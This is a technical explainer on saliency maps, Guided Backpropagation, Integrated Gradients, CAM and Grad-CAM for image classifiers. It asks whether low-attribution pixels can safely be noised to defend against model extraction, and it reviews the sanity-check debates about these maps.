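# Finding the pixels an image classifier ignores with saliency and class activation maps, and the dual use of interpretability tools

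## Image classifiers, attribution maps and what it means to ignore a pixel

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "elephant" or "coffee mug". An attribution map is an array that scores each pixel or region of the photograph for its importance to one label. Researchers developed these maps to explain predictions. Someone who wants to know why a classifier labeled a photograph "elephant" can check whether the highest scores fall on the elephant. The lowest scores can also be useful, because if changing certain pixels makes no difference to the label, the classifier's owner can change them for another purpose, such as security.

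In *Neural Network Security*, a 2020 conference paper, Guiga and Roscoe looked for pixels that a classifier ignores in a photograph of an African elephant. The classifier, a network called VGG19, gave the correct label a probability of 99.48%. They computed an attribution map for that label, selected 1,038 pixels with low scores and added strong random noise to them. The label stayed "African elephant" in all 100 trials, with an average probability of 98.92%. They added the noise to stop outsiders from reconstructing the network's weights from its outputs.

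The method assumes that the classifier's answer does not depend on the chosen pixels. This can mean several things, and a set of pixels can meet one definition but not another.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. The red values together form one channel, as do the green values and the blue values. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high with 3 channels, which makes 3,072 numbers. A CIFAR-10 classifier turns these into ten numbers, one per category.

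Most work on attribution maps has used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), although a newer design, the transformer, has since replaced them in some applications. A CNN is a stack of layers, each of which takes a block of numbers and computes another from it. The university course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* give a small example for CIFAR-10.

The network first passes the image through a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across it. A filter is a block of weights, for instance 5 pixels by 5 pixels by 3 channels, or 75 weights. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the image value beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The grid of results is that filter's feature map. A large value means the patch of image at that position matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle or a blob of colour.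 Twelve filters produce twelve feature maps, so the layer's output measures 32 by 32 by 12.

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) comes next. It computes ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged. A pooling layer then shrinks each feature map, here from 32 by 32 to 16 by 16. Finally, a fully connected layer computes ten weighted sums, each over all the remaining numbers. Larger networks such as VGG19 repeat the convolution, ReLU and pooling steps many times before they reach the fully connected layers, and their last feature maps are much coarser than the image. Training sets the weights and biases, and the rest of the design is fixed in advance.

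The ten sums at the end are the class scores, also known as logits. A class score can be any number, positive or negative. To get probabilities, the network passes the scores through the softmax function, which for class c is

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

where S_c is the score of class c and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose there are only three classes, and the scores are 5 for "elephant", 2 for "mug" and 1 for "dog". Softmax gives "elephant" a probability of about 94%. If the score for "mug" now drops to 0, the probability of "elephant" rises to about 98%, although its own score has not moved. Probabilities therefore mix evidence for one class with evidence against the others. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this as their reason for using scores when they generated pictures typical of a class, and they built their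 attribution maps on class scores too.

### The gradient and the attribution map

Because every layer is a simple arithmetic step, we can calculate how fast a class score changes when one number in the image changes very slightly. This rate is the derivative of the score with respect to that number, and the gradient is the list of derivatives for every number in the image. If the derivative at a pixel's red value is 0.3, raising that value by 0.1 raises the class score by about 0.03. If the derivative is negative, raising the value lowers the score. The network's owner can compute all the derivatives in a single backward pass through the layers using backpropagation, the same procedure used to adjust the weights during training.

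Simonyan and colleagues interpret a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs the least change to affect the score the most. They start from a simpler classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. In that classifier, the derivative at a pixel equals the pixel's weight and predicts the effect of changes of any size. In a deep network, it is reliable only for small changes to the image. A derivative computed on the elephant photograph describes the effect of tiny changes to that photograph, so it may not predict the effect of strong noise.

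The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* divides attribution methods into two families. Gradient-based methods use derivatives, are usually faster to compute, and require access to the network's internals. Perturbation-based methods alter parts of the image and record how the output changes, so they work on any classifier that can be run on the altered images. Both return a score for each pixel.

There are no known correct scores to check an attribution map against. The chapter includes a photograph of a dog next to a book, which the network VGG-16 classified as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. A plain gradient map highlighted the dog and some areas around the book. Grad-CAM, which uses the last layer of feature maps, highlighted only the area of the book. A defender who used the Grad-CAM map to find unimportant pixels would have picked the ones showing the dog.

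### Three senses of "does not depend on"

In the narrowest sense, a classifier does not depend on a pixel if the gradient of the class score there is near zero, meaning that a very small change to that pixel alone barely changes the score. Pixels in a patch of plain sky behind the elephant might qualify. This definition does not cover larger changes or changes to several pixels at once.

In a more practical sense, a classifier ignores a set of pixels if its prediction stays the same after someone changes them, for example by painting them grey, blurring them or adding noise of a given strength. The result means little unless both the change and what counts as "the same" are specified. Guiga and Roscoe counted a prediction as unchanged if the label stayed the same. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) sets a harder test, in which the network's confidence in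 the class must stay at 90% or more of its original value with the rest of the image blurred. When Guiga and Roscoe enlarged their set on the elephant photograph to 5,820 pixels, the label stayed the same in every trial, but its average probability fell to about 57%, so the set would fail the 90% test.

The remaining sense is sufficiency, which means that the pixels left over are enough for the prediction. If the trunk and tusks on a blank background still get the label "elephant", then the body, the grass and the sky were dispensable together. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) defines a sufficient explanation as a minimal set of pixels, with none redundant, that keeps the classification when all the others are masked. Masking the other pixels and rerunning the classifier tests this. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal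 Explanations* (2026) gives the rule that if masking does not change the classification, the unmasked part is sufficient. This applies the stated-change test to everything outside the kept pixels, with masking as the change.

*MiSS* (2026), a paper on classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, describes a much stricter version of sufficiency from formal logic, in which the kept features must guarantee the prediction whatever values the others take. The paper notes that querying the classifier cannot establish this over a continuous range of inputs, because there are infinitely many cases to try. Even with ordinary digital colour, where each channel takes one of 256 values, ten free pixels have more than 10^72 possible settings. When researchers report that part of an image suffices, they nearly always mean that it preserved the prediction when the rest was masked or blurred in one particular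 way.

Neither of these senses implies the other. Pixels that matter a great deal can have a zero gradient, as an example with two pixels and one ReLU shows. Let the pixels have values a and b, let the ReLU output be max(0, 1 − a − b), and let the class score be 1 minus that output. With a = 1 and b = 1, the ReLU output is 0 and the score is 1. Changing either pixel slightly leaves the score at 1, so both derivatives are zero. Setting only one pixel to 0 also leaves the score at 1, but setting both to 0 drops it to 0. The chapter *Saliency Maps* calls this problem saturation. A unit stuck at its limit passes back a gradient of zero, and a gradient map then marks its inputs as unimportant.

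The opposite case is a photograph of a basket of strawberries. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares maps based on local sensitivity with a method that searches for the smallest part of an image that preserves the output. The sensitivity maps highlight every strawberry, since each one affects the score. The search keeps only one or a few, because they are enough to produce the label. Most of the strawberries therefore have high attribution even though the classifier could label the image without them.

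Two sets of pixels can each be safe to change while their union is not. Suppose the basket holds two strawberries and the classifier needs only one of them. Masking either one is harmless, but masking both removes the evidence. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* points out that one image often has several minimal sufficient sets, so a photograph has no single list of "the pixels the classifier ignores".

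Small effects also add up. If 5,000 pixel values each have a derivative of 0.001 and all rise by 1, the class score rises by 5, provided the linear approximation holds that far. If each moves up or down by 1 at random instead, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.07. The direction of the change can matter more than its size. Guiga and Roscoe's noise had a mean of 125 and a standard deviation of 25, so it pushed practically every chosen pixel the same way, which makes it a tougher test than noise centred on zero.

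### Low-attribution pixels and ignorable sets

A low-attribution pixel is one whose score in a given map falls below a chosen threshold. An ignorable set is a set of pixels that someone can change together, in a stated way, without changing the prediction. The map is enough to identify the low-attribution pixels, but finding out whether they form an ignorable set requires changing them in that way and running the classifier again. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) made a similar argument for its own maps, which are testable because they come from explicit edits to the image.

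Guiga and Roscoe applied the same network, noise and selection rule to photographs of an elephant and a coffee mug. With the threshold at 0.4 of the map's highest value, they changed 4,109 pixels of the elephant photograph, and the label stayed the same in every trial. On the mug they changed 5,593 pixels, and the label changed in every trial. At a threshold of 0.25, the mug kept its label in every trial, though the label's average probability fell from 89.09% to 59.79%. The test is necessary because a defender could not have known from the threshold alone that the pixels below 0.4 were ignorable in the elephant photograph but not in the mug photograph.

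The pixels that can be ignored also depend on the network. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared minimal sufficient sets across network designs and found that they differ in size and position, with the ConvNext and EVA models differing markedly from the others. Pixels that can be altered without changing one classifier's label may be needed for another's. The study also found that misclassified images tend to have larger sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, which would leave less of the image free to change.

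### What an attacker knows

Whether changing an image protects anything depends on the attacker, so security researchers start by writing down a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Most of the vocabulary comes from a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

An attacker with white-box access knows the system's internals, especially the network's weights, and can compute gradients exactly as the owner can. An attacker with black-box access can only submit images and see the outputs, which may be full probabilities or just a label. This attacker cannot run backpropagation but can still alter an image piece by piece and watch how the output changes. NIST calls the cases in between "gray-box". Guiga and Roscoe consider a gray-box attacker who knows the network's architecture but not its weights, and who can send as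 many queries as necessary.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a hardly perceptible change can do this to a deep network, and that the same change can fool a second network trained on different data. They searched for the change that most increased the network's error, which is a much harsher test than random noise. Even if the label stays the same through 100 random draws of a set of pixels, a carefully chosen change to those pixels may still flip it, so they are ignorable only for the kind of change tested.

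Model extraction means recovering a network's weights or behaviour from its responses to queries. In the version Guiga and Roscoe considered, the attacker sends many random inputs, records the returned probabilities and trains a copy with the same architecture until its outputs match. The owner loses intellectual property. The attacker can also compute gradients on the copy, which make adversarial examples easier to create.

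An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it. NIST observes that researchers in this field have repeatedly published defences after testing them against fairly weak attackers, and that stronger attacks then broke those defences. It calls for evaluation against strong adaptive attacks. An adaptive attacker might weaken a defence built on low-attribution pixels by crafting queries so that the added noise has little effect on the answers. Guiga and Roscoe raised that possibility but left it to future work, and the attacker in their experiments sent random inputs.

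## Gradient saliency and Guided Backpropagation

The simplest attribution map uses the gradient of a class score directly. Guided Backpropagation changes one step of that computation and produces sharp outlines where the gradient produces speckle. Tests since 2018 suggest that much of this sharper picture comes from the photograph and little from the classifier, so its low scores may not reliably show which pixels the classifier ignores.

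### From gradient to saliency map

Write the image as a list of numbers I and the score of class c as S_c(I). Close to a given photograph I₀, the score is approximately a weighted sum of these numbers:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved surface with the plane tangent to it at one point. The weights w are the derivatives at I₀, computed in a single backward pass.

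A colour photograph has three derivatives per pixel, and a map needs one score. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value over the three colour channels. For the pixel in row i and column j,

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k \in \{R,G,B\}} |w_{ijk}|$$

To produce their published maps, they did this for ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph and averaged the results.

The absolute value discards the sign, so the map no longer shows whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the class score. Taking the maximum also discards the two smaller channels. Suppose one pixel has derivatives of 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1 for red, green and blue, and another has 0.2 for all three. Their scores in the map are 0.3 and 0.2. If we raise all three channels by 1, the linear approximation predicts a change of 0.1 from the first pixel and 0.6 from the second, so the pixel with the lower score has six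 times the effect. Derivatives also add up or cancel across pixels, so a defender who plans to push thousands of low-scoring pixels in the same direction should keep the signs.

In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues used both the high and low scores in a saliency map to locate objects in photographs. They sampled the object's colours from pixels above the 95th percentile and the background's colours from pixels below the 30th. A segmentation program then divided the whole picture by colour. They added this step because the map might highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, in which case a threshold alone would count the rest as background. In that year's ImageNet localisation contest, the method had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had been given object locations during training. The low-scoring pixels were good enough for sampling the background, but a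 classifier can still use the background to reach its label.

### Repairs for noise and saturation

Saliency maps are usually speckled, and saturation can give an important pixel a gradient of zero. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a common fix for each problem. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the maps computed for many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

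Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by collecting gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline image x̄, usually all zeros, which stands for the absence of any content, and runs in a straight line to the real image x. The score of pixel value i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the saturated pair of pixels in the previous section, this gives each pixel 0.5 where the plain gradient gives 0. However, any pixel whose value equals its baseline gets a score of exactly zero, because the factor in front of the integral is zero. With an all-zero baseline, a black pixel therefore looks unimportant even if the classifier depends on its being black.

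### Three backward rules at a ReLU

The gradient, the deconvolutional network and Guided Backpropagation all send a signal from the class score back to the pixels, but they treat ReLUs differently. Let y be the input to a ReLU when the network processed the image, and let R be the signal that reaches that ReLU from the layer above on the way back.

A ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative inputs, so the plain gradient passes R down if y is positive and passes zero otherwise.

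Zeiler and Fergus introduced the deconvolutional network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to show which patterns in an image activate a particular feature map. It runs the layers in reverse and applies the ReLU to the returning signal R, passing R down if it is positive and zero otherwise, regardless of y. Simonyan and colleagues showed that its other steps match those of the ordinary gradient.

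In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two conditions in a method they named Guided Backpropagation, which passes R down only if y and R are both positive. They blocked negative signals because these come from neurons that lower the activity of the unit under study, and they wanted to show what raises it. They also needed a method for a network without pooling layers, because the deconvolutional network relies on max-pooling layers to record the positions of the maxima. They noted that neither modified rule computes a true gradient.

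A network with two pixels and three hidden units shows how much the choice of rule matters. Let the class score be

$$S = 2h_1 - h_2 + 3h_3$$

with

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 2), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

and let the image be x = (1, 2). The three ReLUs receive 2, 1 and −1, so h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1, h₃ = 0 and the class score is 3. On the way back, the signals that arrive at the ReLUs are the coefficients 2, −1 and 3.

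| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Map for (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input y | 2 | 1 | −1 | |
| Arriving signal R | 2 | −1 | 3 | |
| Passed by the plain gradient | 2 | −1 | 0 | (1, 3) |
| Passed by the deconvolutional network | 2 | 0 | 3 | (5, −1) |
| Passed by Guided Backpropagation | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 2) |

Each map adds up the signal passed at each unit times that unit's weights for the two pixels. These weights are (1, 1) for h₁ and (1, −1) for h₂ and h₃, so the plain gradient map is 2 × (1, 1) − 1 × (1, −1) = (1, 3).

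The plain gradient ranks x₂ above x₁, the deconvolutional network ranks x₁ above x₂, and Guided Backpropagation ranks them equally. Only the plain gradient correctly predicts the effect of small changes, since raising x₂ by 0.1 raises the score to 3.3 and raising x₁ by 0.1 raises it to 3.1. A defender looking for the less important pixel would pick x₁ from the gradient and x₂ from the deconvolutional map. Picking x₂ would be a bad choice, because setting it to zero lowers the score from 3 to 0, while setting x₁ to zero lowers it only to 2.

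Guided Backpropagation has a further problem for anyone who looks for ignored pixels among a map's lowest values. If the class score were −h₂, the plain gradient would be (−1, 1) and the Guided Backpropagation map would be (0, 0). Both pixels affect the score, but only through h₂, which lowers it, and Guided Backpropagation discards the negative gradient at that unit. A pixel with a value of zero in the map can therefore count heavily against the class.

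### Does Guided Backpropagation recover the image?

If a map explains why a network chose one class, the map for a different class should look different. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, tested this by computing maps from the network VGG-16 for a photograph of a tabby cat, using the top class and several random classes. The saliency map changed greatly from class to class, while the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed. They then measured the distance between the maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The average distance was much larger for saliency maps than for Guided Backpropagation.

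Nie and colleagues explain this with a network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. A filter in this layer produces a positive output when its pattern correlates positively with a patch of the image. The filters that respond to a patch therefore all partly resemble it, although each is mostly random. Guided Backpropagation removes the negative signals, then adds up these filters' patterns with positive weights. The random parts cancel and the shared part, which is the patch itself, remains. With enough filters, the map is approximately a copy of the image, whichever class score it started from. The plain gradient keeps signals of both signs, so the shared part cancels too and leaves noise.

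In this random network, low scores in a Guided Backpropagation map fall where the image itself has low values, so a defender who chose pixels by those scores would learn nothing about the classifier.

The theory also predicts that the effect should disappear when a network has too few filters for their size, because larger filters require more of them for a good copy. A filter 3 pixels by 3 pixels by 3 channels has only 27 weights, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand such filters are enough for an error below 0.1. A unit in a fully connected layer takes the entire image as input, which requires 150,528 weights for a 224 by 224 pixel image with three channels. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable cat, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and the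 image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the fully connected network did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters. With max-pooling, the deconvolutional network behaves much like Guided Backpropagation and also recovers the image.

In a trained classifier, the recovery is only partial. Trained filters in the first layer mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. To find out which layers were responsible, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into the lower layers of VGG-16 and left the upper layers random. The map lost more background with each trained convolutional layer they added. Training the fully connected layers, which turn features into class scores, made almost no difference. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 labeled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The saliency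 map changed significantly, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

Gu and Tresp (2019) replied in a short workshop paper, *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, that information about the class does remain. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC2012, a collection of photographs that often show several kinds of object, and made a Guided Backpropagation map for each object class in a photograph. When they compared the maps in pairs, the backward rule had filtered out nearly the same pixels in both, but the maps' average scores were not always equal. The difference between the two averages, divided by the larger one, ranged from 0 to 0.8. Published pictures hide this difference because researchers rescale every map to the same range.

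A difference in averages is weak evidence on its own because multiplying a whole map by a constant changes its average without changing the ranking of its pixels. Gu and Tresp's more informative remedy is to divide each colour channel of both maps by its sum, subtract one map from the other and keep the positive remainder. If the maps differed only by a constant factor, nothing would remain. For a photograph of a vulture, the remainder covered the bird's head, but it covered the wings after an adversarial change made the network classify the image as "kite". They also perturbed the highest-ranked pixels of adversarial images, which restored more of the network's accuracy when they used their enhanced map than when they used the other maps they compared.

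So the scores in a Guided Backpropagation map carry some information about the class, but extracting it requires a second map. Which pixels score zero hardly depends on the class. For a photograph of a rider on a horse, a defender who collected the zero-scoring pixels would get nearly the same set from the map for "person" as from the map for "horse".

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They computed a map for an image, replaced trained weights with random numbers, and recomputed the map. The altered network can no longer classify images, so a map that explains the trained network should change.

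They randomised the weights in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the input until no trained weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. In independent randomisation, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others as trained. They repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

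In a separate test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" broke the link between images and labels instead of altering the weights. It shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network's accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. The paper then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

They measured similarity with rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores in two maps. They computed it once with the signed scores and once with their absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness and contrast, and a measure based on the directions of edges.

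Randomising the network's weights changed the saliency map and Grad-CAM, a coarse map built from the last convolutional layer's feature maps. Guided Backpropagation showed no real change even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, the product of Guided Backpropagation and an enlarged Grad-CAM map, did not change either, even though the Grad-CAM map did. On an X-ray of a child's hand, the Guided Backpropagation map of a network trained to estimate bone age was virtually indistinguishable from that of an untrained network.

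Adebayo and colleagues list Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but its results are less clear-cut than the saliency map's. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had the highest similarity scores under SSIM, so whether Grad-CAM passes depends partly on the measure.

The signs of the Integrated Gradients scores became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, and the signed rank correlation fell to zero. But the maps of absolute values stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several rounds of randomisation. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so shapes in the image reappear in the map even when the gradient is random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the signed rank correlation dropped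 to near zero once the last layer was random. Dropping the signs, as the saliency map of 2013 does, removes the part of an Integrated Gradients map that responded most to the weights.

Guided Backpropagation maps also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues used a network with one convolutional layer to show why edges appear. The gradient at a pixel depends on which ReLUs around it are active, and the pattern of active ReLUs stays the same across a uniform region but changes at an edge.

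The failure of Guided Backpropagation is a serious problem for a defender. Two networks with the same design but different weights may ignore different pixels, and if they do, a map that is identical for both must be wrong for at least one of them.

### Disputes over the randomisation tests

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the outcome depends on the images. An MNIST image holds one digit on an empty background. A random network and a trained one may both produce a map of the digit, and for the trained network that map is correct. The similarity then reflects the task and is weak evidence about the method.

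They therefore built tasks in which part of the image was irrelevant by design. In one, every image combined two small photographs, one from each of two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the photograph from the first group determined the label, and the photographs' positions varied at random. They trained ResNet18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. In their examples, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso, while for an untrained network both methods highlighted both photographs. Guided Backpropagation can evidently give low scores to a region that a classifier has learned to ignore. But the task was artificial, and the plain gradient did equally well on it.

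Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the randomisation test because a map passes by looking different after randomisation, and random speckle always does. They proved that SSIM gives very low similarity to maps of unrelated noise, so a useless map passes easily. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why saliency maps do well. They also ran occlusion tests, which blur parts of an image and compare the effect with the map's scores. In these tests, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, reversing the ranking from the randomisation tests.

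A failing method can also be modified to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) uses the gradients of all the class scores, instead of only the chosen class's, and lets the classes compete for each pixel. With this change, two methods that had done badly passed. One multiplies the gradient by the image. The other, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Letting the classes compete resembles Gu and Tresp's subtraction, and both suggest that much of the map for a single class is common to all classes.

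Theorists have since extended the explanation beyond Guided Backpropagation. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) traces the failure of many methods with modified backward rules to convergence, in which the signal loses its dependence on the starting class as it passes down through the layers. Methods that use the true gradient, or that treat the network as a black box, do not have this problem. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, cover Guided Backpropagation, LRP and two related methods with one account. They measure how closely a map R aligns with the image x by the cosine of the angle between them:

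$$\alpha(R, x) = \frac{\langle R, x \rangle}{\|R\|\,\|x\|}$$

Each of these methods removes negative terms during the backward pass, and Zheng and colleagues prove that this pulls the signal towards the image. Their version of the recovery theorem requires weaker assumptions about the random weights than that of Nie and colleagues. Nie and colleagues concluded that the recovered image is in principle unrelated to the network's decision, but Zheng and colleagues regard it as the input information that the network uses in deciding. On either view, the values in the map are not importance scores for the pixels, so a defender who ranks pixels by them is not ranking them by importance.

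Researchers still use the randomisation tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomisation to a transformer image classifier, finds low similarity between the maps from before and after randomisation, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. Given Binder and colleagues' noise result, that conclusion is too strong, because low similarity shows only that the map changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, still uses Guided Backpropagation as its example of a method that fails the sanity checks, and attributes the failure to the modified backward rule. More generally, it attributes such failures to choices that researchers leave unstated. A defender who reports a set of low-attribution pixels would need to state at least the backward rule, the class and whether the scores kept their signs.

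Binder and colleagues also made an argument about low scores. They split the network into its lower layers φ and its upper layers g, so that the class score is g(φ(x)). If φ does not respond to a pixel, the class score cannot depend on that pixel, whether g is trained or random. A correct map must therefore give the pixel a low score both before and after g is randomised. They tested this on VGG-16 by computing LRP maps before and after randomising only the layers above the twelfth. The surface of a lake, a person's skin and a stretch of grass had low scores in both maps.

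A map that is insensitive to the upper layers may therefore still correctly identify pixels that no class uses. Those pixels would suit a defender well, because changing them should be safe for any label. But this holds only if the lower layers stay unresponsive when the defender changes the pixels. The first layer of a trained network responds mainly to edges, and a smooth lake has few. Strong random noise of the kind Guiga and Roscoe added would create edges all over the lake.

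## Class activation maps, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

Saliency maps and Guided Backpropagation carry a signal from the class score back to the pixels, while class activation maps stop at the last convolutional layer. They score each cell of that layer's coarse grid, and software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. These maps differ much more from class to class than the pixel-level maps do, but a single score may cover hundreds of pixels.

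### Each position's share of the class score

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that end with global average pooling and a single fully connected layer. The pooling step replaces each feature map from the last convolutional layer with its average, and the fully connected layer computes the class scores from these averages.

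Let A^k_ij be the value of feature map k at row i and column j, let Z be the number of positions in the map, and let w_k^c be the weight that connects feature map k to class c. Leaving out the bias, the class score is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The second form only adds the terms in a different order. M^c is the class activation map. The class score is the average of its cells, so we can see exactly how much each position contributes. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

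This works only if the network computes its class scores from the last feature maps by averaging and one weighted sum. AlexNet and the VGG networks instead have several fully connected layers there, with ReLUs in between. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed those layers, added a new convolutional layer, the pooling step and a new final layer, and retrained the networks on 1.3 million images. In most cases this lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. AlexNet's error rate rose more, from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers brought it back down to 44.9%. A defender who rebuilds a network in this way gets a map of the rebuilt network, which may not ignore the same pixels as the original.

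### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, made the method work without rebuilding or retraining the network. They replaced the weight w_k^c with the gradient of the class score, averaged over all positions in feature map k:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The map L^c has the same size as the feature maps. The last steps are to enlarge it to the image's size and, usually, rescale its values to between 0 and 1.

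In a network with CAM's architecture, the derivative of S_c with respect to A^k_ij is w_k^c/Z at every position, so its average, α_k^c, is also w_k^c/Z. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM divided by Z, a constant that rescaling removes. In other networks, the derivative varies across positions and images, and α_k^c only approximates how much feature map k matters.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only what supports the class. Negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. When they used the maps to locate objects in ImageNet photographs, leaving out the ReLU raised the error rate from 59.65% to 74.98%. The ReLU is therefore worth keeping when looking for the object, but it is less helpful when looking for ignored pixels, because it gives a score of zero to regions that lower the class score.

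They also masked patches of 2,510 photographs and compared the effects with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 would mean that the map ranks the patches exactly by their effect. Grad-CAM's correlation is higher but still a weak basis for deciding which patches are safe to change.

### Three kinds of zero

A small example shows why a zero in a Grad-CAM map is ambiguous. Take two feature maps with two rows and two columns, and give them weights of 1 and −1:

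$$1\cdot\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix} - 1\cdot\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 2 & 3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & -3\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\; \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Three cells end up at zero, each for a different reason. At the top right, neither filter's pattern was present. At the bottom left, both filters responded equally strongly, and their opposite weights made the responses cancel. At the bottom right, the second filter's strong response counted against the class, and the ReLU set the negative sum to zero.

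Suppose these are CAM weights, so the class score is the average of the four cells before the ReLU, which is −0.5. If a defender's noise destroys the first filter's pattern at the bottom left but not the second's, that cell drops to −2 and the class score to −1. If the noise instead destroys the pattern at the bottom right, the score rises to 0.25. Noise could also lower the score to −1 by triggering a response of 2 from the second filter at the top right, where the cell is inactive.

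A defender can avoid most of this ambiguity. Keeping the map from before the ReLU shows which cells are negative. Adding up the absolute values of the weighted feature maps also separates cancellation from inactivity, since the total is 4 at the bottom left and 0 at the top right. Selvaraju and colleagues proposed reversing the sign of the gradient to highlight the regions that count against a class. In the example, this would give the bottom right cell a 3 and every other cell a zero, so it wouldn't distinguish cancellation from inactivity.

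### Enlarging a coarse grid

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces feature maps of 14 by 14. The class activation map therefore starts with 196 values, one for each block of 16 by 16 pixels. Bilinear interpolation fills in the rest by averaging the nearest values, with closer ones counting for more. In ResNet, a common design with maps of only 7 by 7, each value covers 1,024 pixels. Interpolation then produces 99.9% of the values in the finished map, as Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues point out in *CAMERAS*.

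Between a cell with a score of 1 and a neighbour with a score of 0, the interpolated values fall steadily, whatever the photograph shows there. If a defender sets the threshold at 0.4, only a pixel's distance from the two cells determines whether it counts as low-attribution.

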